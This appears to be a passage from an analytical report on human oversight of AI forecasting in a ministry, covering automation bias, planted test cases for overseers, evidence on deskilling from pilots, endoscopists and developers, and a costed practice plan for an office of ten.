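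These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of gas. A forecast that helps a ministry decide whether to buy a reserve probably isn't a safety component, so Article 14 may never apply to the gas official.

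Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people can't reliably do what rules like this require. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The more demanding ones call for overseers to have the power to override the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. Green replies that when people override algorithms, they mostly make the results worse, that explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Government agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which Green thinks is harder than making the prediction.

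Green also argues that such rules do harm by making a flawed system look safe and by shifting blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. When police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can actually oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve.

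Green's claim about human ability doesn't hold for some kinds of error. An official doesn't have to forecast better than the AI to notice that a forecast is for the wrong pipeline or that two probabilities contradict each other. Green himself mentions the child-welfare hotline whose staff overrode many wrong risk scores. Even unreliable oversight can be worth having. Catching a third of the bad forecasts about gas reserves would save a lot of money, as long as the official checks each suspicion before acting on it. Overseers also have work besides catching errors, such as deciding how much weight to give a week without heating.

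These replies don't refute his second argument. A check that catches a third of errors is useful, but a ministry that believes it catches nearly all of them will accept a worse forecaster or leave a narrower safety margin. The ministry would be safer choosing a forecaster it was willing to use without oversight on most questions. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias looks especially weak. Skitka's students knew that the aid made mistakes, and even overestimated how many, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

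### What keeps people alert

Telling people they will be held accountable may not help much more than warnings do. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers told trained pilots in airline-style cockpits that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. A ministry therefore shouldn't rely on an official's memory of having checked the sources, and should have the software record which ones the official opened.

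Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. Green cites two experiments in which prompts of this kind improved how people worked with algorithms. The drawback for forecasts is that people tend to give their own estimates too much weight. The Validators in Ming's pilot study, who guessed first, did badly. The official could get much of the benefit by first writing down facts instead of an estimate, such as what the grid operator's engineer said that week, and what would have to be true for the risk to be high. The official then has no number to defend and can easily spot any fact that the AI's explanation leaves out.

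Another remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established way to prevent complacency in monitoring experiments. A ministry could withhold the AI's forecast on one question in ten until the official has answered it, which might also help the official stay in practice. The ministry should not do this for urgent decisions, and the official should see the AI's forecast before anyone acts.

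Airports plant test cases for their baggage screeners. The scanner's software sometimes inserts a fake image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, and soon afterwards shows the screener whether they caught it. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags.

A ministry could do the same with forecasts. Suppose the official reads 200 a year and six are badly wrong. Adding 20 faulty ones would raise the share of forecasts with a fault to find from 3% to 12%. The planted faults would have to be in the question, the sources or the reasoning, because nobody knows the right probability and so nobody can plant a wrong one. For example, the explanation could treat three copies of one report as independent, or use last year's contract. The software would have to reveal the fault as soon as the official responded, so that no planted forecast could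 affect a decision.

The planted cases would also give a rough measure of the official's alertness, just as planted errors can test an AI checker. If the official caught 14 of the 20, the true detection rate for such faults would probably be between 46% and 88%. Green wants agencies to collect this kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight.

Planted cases would probably lead to more false alarms, since people report targets more often when they expect to find them. If the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 15%, the official would wrongly flag about ten more forecasts a year and have to spend time checking each one. The experiments on rare targets give good reason to expect planted cases to work, but nobody seems to have tested planted cases on people who read forecasts for a living.

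The official also has to decide how to spend limited time. Suppose there is time either to skim all 200 forecasts or to examine 20 closely, and that skimming catches 10% of the bad forecasts it covers while close examination catches 60%. Skimming all 200 catches 0.6 bad forecasts a year on average, while closely examining 20 at random catches only 0.36. Close examination does better than skimming if the 20 include more than one of the six bad forecasts.

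The official is more likely to find errors by checking forecasts that are close to a decision threshold or that the checklist for unfamiliar cases has flagged. Checking the forecasts behind the highest-stakes decisions makes each error caught more valuable, even if it doesn't find more of them. Bad forecasts should also be more common in a well-chosen sample, which makes people more likely to notice them. A few random forecasts are worth adding, because otherwise the official won't find out what the selection rule misses.

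A program can run the same checks on all 200 forecasts, looking for contradictions and repeated sources, and send the official only those that fail. This puts the official in the position of Skitka's students, who missed about 40% of the events that their aid didn't announce but only 3% of the same events when they had no aid. The official should therefore still examine some of the forecasts that pass.

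Most of this evidence suggests that alertness depends on how an organisation arranges the work. People monitored an automated system well when they had no other task, but poorly when they were busy and its reliability never changed. They also missed rare targets more often than common ones. Individuals do differ, and one of Skitka's students followed none of the wrong instructions. But there is little sign that training or willpower can keep people alert. Overseers should keep the skill of examining a forecast closely when something prompts them to, and the ministry has to provide the prompt and the time.

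A ministry with nobody to check the AI's forecasts should allow for errors that will go uncaught. If 3% of forecasts miss a true risk of 30% and the rest are accurate, a forecast of 7.3% means a risk of about 8% (0.97 × 7.3% + 0.03 × 30%). The ministry should therefore buy the reserve when the forecast is 7.3%, unless it has already used the AI's record to correct the forecasts for such errors.

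## Keeping the skills in practice

An official who has relied on an AI forecaster for five years may not have made a careful forecast of their own in that time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in factories and power plants. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the person no longer gets the practice they need to take over. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite their lack of practice.

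Bainbridge distinguished knowing how a process works from knowing what it is doing now. People learn how a process works only by trying things and seeing the results, and they find this knowledge harder to recall if they rarely use it. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its current state. A gas official also needs both kinds of knowledge, how to trace a claim to its source and what has happened around the pipeline this month, and practising on old cases helps only with tracing claims.

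When Bainbridge wrote, automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand, and she warned that later generations would not have those skills. A ministry could face the same problem fairly soon. If one randomly chosen person in an office of ten is replaced each year, then after seven years about half the staff will have arrived since the AI did. They may never learn to forecast, and their longer-serving colleagues may forget how.

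### Which abilities fade

Pilots seem to keep their ability to fly by hand better than their ability to work out what is going on. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. When the pilots flew by hand, they mostly stayed on course and close to their assigned speeds and altitudes, though only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off.

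The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no significant navigation errors.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments give false readings.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem |
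|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| Airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many didn't look at the other instruments. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

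Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the errors don't prove that the pilots had lost any skill. Their paper describes a 1971 study that gives better evidence of forgetting. Pilots who stopped flying for four months retained their hand-eye skills well but became much worse at tasks such as remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors (the correlation was 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates may stay in practice, though people prone to distraction might do worse anyway. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the simulated failures, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

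Almost all of a gas official's work is the kind that pilots forgot how to do. But the official usually has days to decide and can look up a forgotten method, while a pilot has minutes at most.

### Endoscopists after working with AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expertise comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out growths. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, on days when the AI was off. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

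A later trial did not find such a drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

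| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after working with it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The odds of finding an adenoma in Poland fell by 31% after adjusting for differences between patients, with a 95% interval from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with an interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Both results are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but it may also be that the Norwegian doctors lost none and the fall in Poland had another cause.

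The fall could have had other causes. The Polish centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies after they began using the AI, because the country had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients were also different, though the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change. The centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a few months of high detection by chance.

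Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, giving them a reason to pay attention would have helped more than retraining.

A third study also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a single centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection held steady in the rooms without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seem to have improved.

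Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to lose much skill quickly. But the doctors in Poland and at the single centre still did many colonoscopies without AI, which kept them in practice. An official who receives an AI forecast for every question gets no such practice, so the studies are only mildly reassuring about forecasting.

### People who learn with AI from the start

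The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that researchers know much more about how people use skills they already have than about how AI affects the learning of new ones.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks that required a programming library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

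The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the tested skill closest to an overseer's work. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers sorted 24 of its users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
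| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than the developers without AI. However, they chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for explanations may learn more anyway. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and the researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged people to let the AI do the work.

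Longer experiments also give mixed results. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. An ordinary AI tutor improved their scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who benefited had mainly asked it to explain concepts.

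This suggests letting a new official use the AI to explain evidence and criticise reasoning, while hiding its probability until the official has reached an answer. That should limit the loss of skill, but it may not make the official any better than practising alone would. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants that hold back answers can prevent losses of skill, but experiments have not yet shown that people who use them later perform better unaided than people who never had AI.

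### What training can add

A short course can make people somewhat better forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock's research team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments with volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6–11% over a control group. The training taught habits such as starting from comparable past cases, updating on new evidence and reviewing one's mistakes.

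An official with the Brier score of an average member of the public (0.138) who improved by that much would score between 0.123 and 0.130. The best AI would still be well ahead at 0.097, so an hour's training is no reason to prefer the official's forecast. The training could still help the official judge whether the AI has chosen sensible comparisons, but the tournaments measured only how well people made their own forecasts, so they don't show whether it does.

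Calibration training works quickly too, but the skill doesn't always transfer. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of eleven sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. An office should therefore train people on questions like the ones they handle at work, and a few rounds of feedback may be enough.

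It is less clear how long the gains last without practice. The tournaments ran for most of a year, but the volunteers were forecasting throughout, so we can't tell from their results how fast an unused skill fades. The brief lessons in lateral reading had no measurable effect after two weeks, which is a reason not to rely on a single course. Bainbridge also doubted that people would remember much from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

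### Whether a good judge of forecasts must have made them

Bainbridge held that people learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. From this, some might conclude that nobody can judge a forecast without having made many. Someone who has forecast 5% for an event that then happened, and has had to work out whether the forecast was wrong or just unlucky, may read an AI's 7% differently from someone who has only been told what calibration means. The developers who were best at finding errors had also written their own code.

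But the claim is too strong. Someone who has never made a forecast can still spot a contradiction, notice that the question is about the wrong pipeline, or call someone in the region to check a report. Even among the developers, the two who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code had the highest average score, though two people are too few to prove much.

Forecasting experience seems most likely to help with judgements that have no clear rule, such as whether a past conflict is a fair comparison for a current one. To test this, an experiment could have sixty newcomers spend the same number of hours either making forecasts and seeing their scores, or studying AI forecasts in which a teacher pointed out the faults. Everyone would then look for new faults, including poorly chosen comparisons. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points,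 thirty people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. If the group that had made forecasts did no better, an office could teach fault-finding directly instead of asking people to make forecasts.

The opposite view is that AI will affect forecasting as calculators affected arithmetic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. If forecasting is similar, officials who leave the calculations to AI might become better at the rest of the work.

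The comparison with calculators works well for looking up base rates and multiplying odds. It works less well for judgement. Margondai and colleagues point out that a student with a calculator still has to work out how to solve the problem, while an AI can work that out too. They consider it an open question whether this makes AI more harmful to skills than earlier tools.

Calculators are also easier to check than forecasts. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and a student who presses the wrong key can often tell from the size of the answer. Rough mental arithmetic won't reveal that a forecast of 7% should have been 12%. The students in those studies were also in school, where they presumably had arithmetic lessons as well as calculators. So the comparison supports letting a machine do the routine work once people understand it, but it provides little evidence about officials who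 never learn to forecast.

### A practice plan for an office of ten

The main reason for an office to practise forecasting is that people may become worse at judging forecasts if they never make any. The office doesn't need to practise just in case its AI forecaster stops working, because it could buy forecasts from a second company for a few dollars each, and they would probably be better than its own. The plan below would take each ordinary member of the office about 40 hours a year.

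| Activity | Who | Total hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two real questions a month, answered before seeing the AI's forecast (20 minutes each) | All ten | 80 |
| A monthly set of ten scored questions (two hours, including feedback) | All ten | 240 |
| Two half-day exercises without AI | All ten | 80 |
| Three extra hours of forecasting a week, for 45 weeks | Two specialists | 270 |
| Preparing exercises and resolving questions | One organiser | 50 |
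| Total | | 720 |

For the two real questions, each person writes down a probability and the main reasons for it, then compares both with the AI's in order to learn from the differences, not to adjust the AI's forecast.

The questions in the monthly set should resolve within a few weeks and cover subjects close to the office's work. Everyone answers without AI, then spends the last half hour reviewing the questions that have resolved since the previous session. Even 120 questions a year are too few to show small changes in a person's accuracy, so the scores are mainly useful as feedback.

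In each half-day exercise, people first review twenty old forecasts with written explanations. The organiser has planted a fault in ten of them, such as a source counted twice or a comparison with the wrong kind of conflict. The kinds of fault should vary each time, since practising on a few familiar ones may not prepare people for others. In the second half, the office must make a decision on a current question without an AI forecast, which shows whether anyone has been following events closely enough to do it.

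The specialists should each follow one region or subject and keep making forecasts without AI. They can also review newcomers' reasoning, and they are the obvious people to ask for a second opinion on overriding an AI forecast. The office is better off with two specialists than one because specialists leave, and it should start training a replacement before one does.

The plan takes 4.5% of the office's time, assuming each person works 1,600 hours a year. At €80 an hour, it costs about €58,000 a year. Suppose the office makes one decision a year like the gas reserve decision, where 3% of forecasts are badly wrong and catching such an error saves €110 million on average. The plan would pay for itself if it raised the chance of catching the error by about two percentage points, ignoring the cost of any extra false alarms. An office that decides only minor purchases could not justify the expense.

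The office should decide in advance what would count as failure. Together, the ten people look for 200 planted faults a year. If they find 60% in the first year, a fall of about 14 percentage points in the second would be large enough to detect reliably, provided the faults were equally hard to find. A fall that size would mean the plan was not maintaining the skill. The organiser should also count false alarms.

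The plan would also fail if people who skipped the practice did just as well. The office could test this by having half its staff skip the monthly set for a year but still take part in the exercises. With five people in each group, the test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 27 points, so several offices should run it and pool their results. If the two groups' pooled scores were about the same, the ministry should drop the monthly set, which takes a third of the hours, and keep testing people with planted faults.
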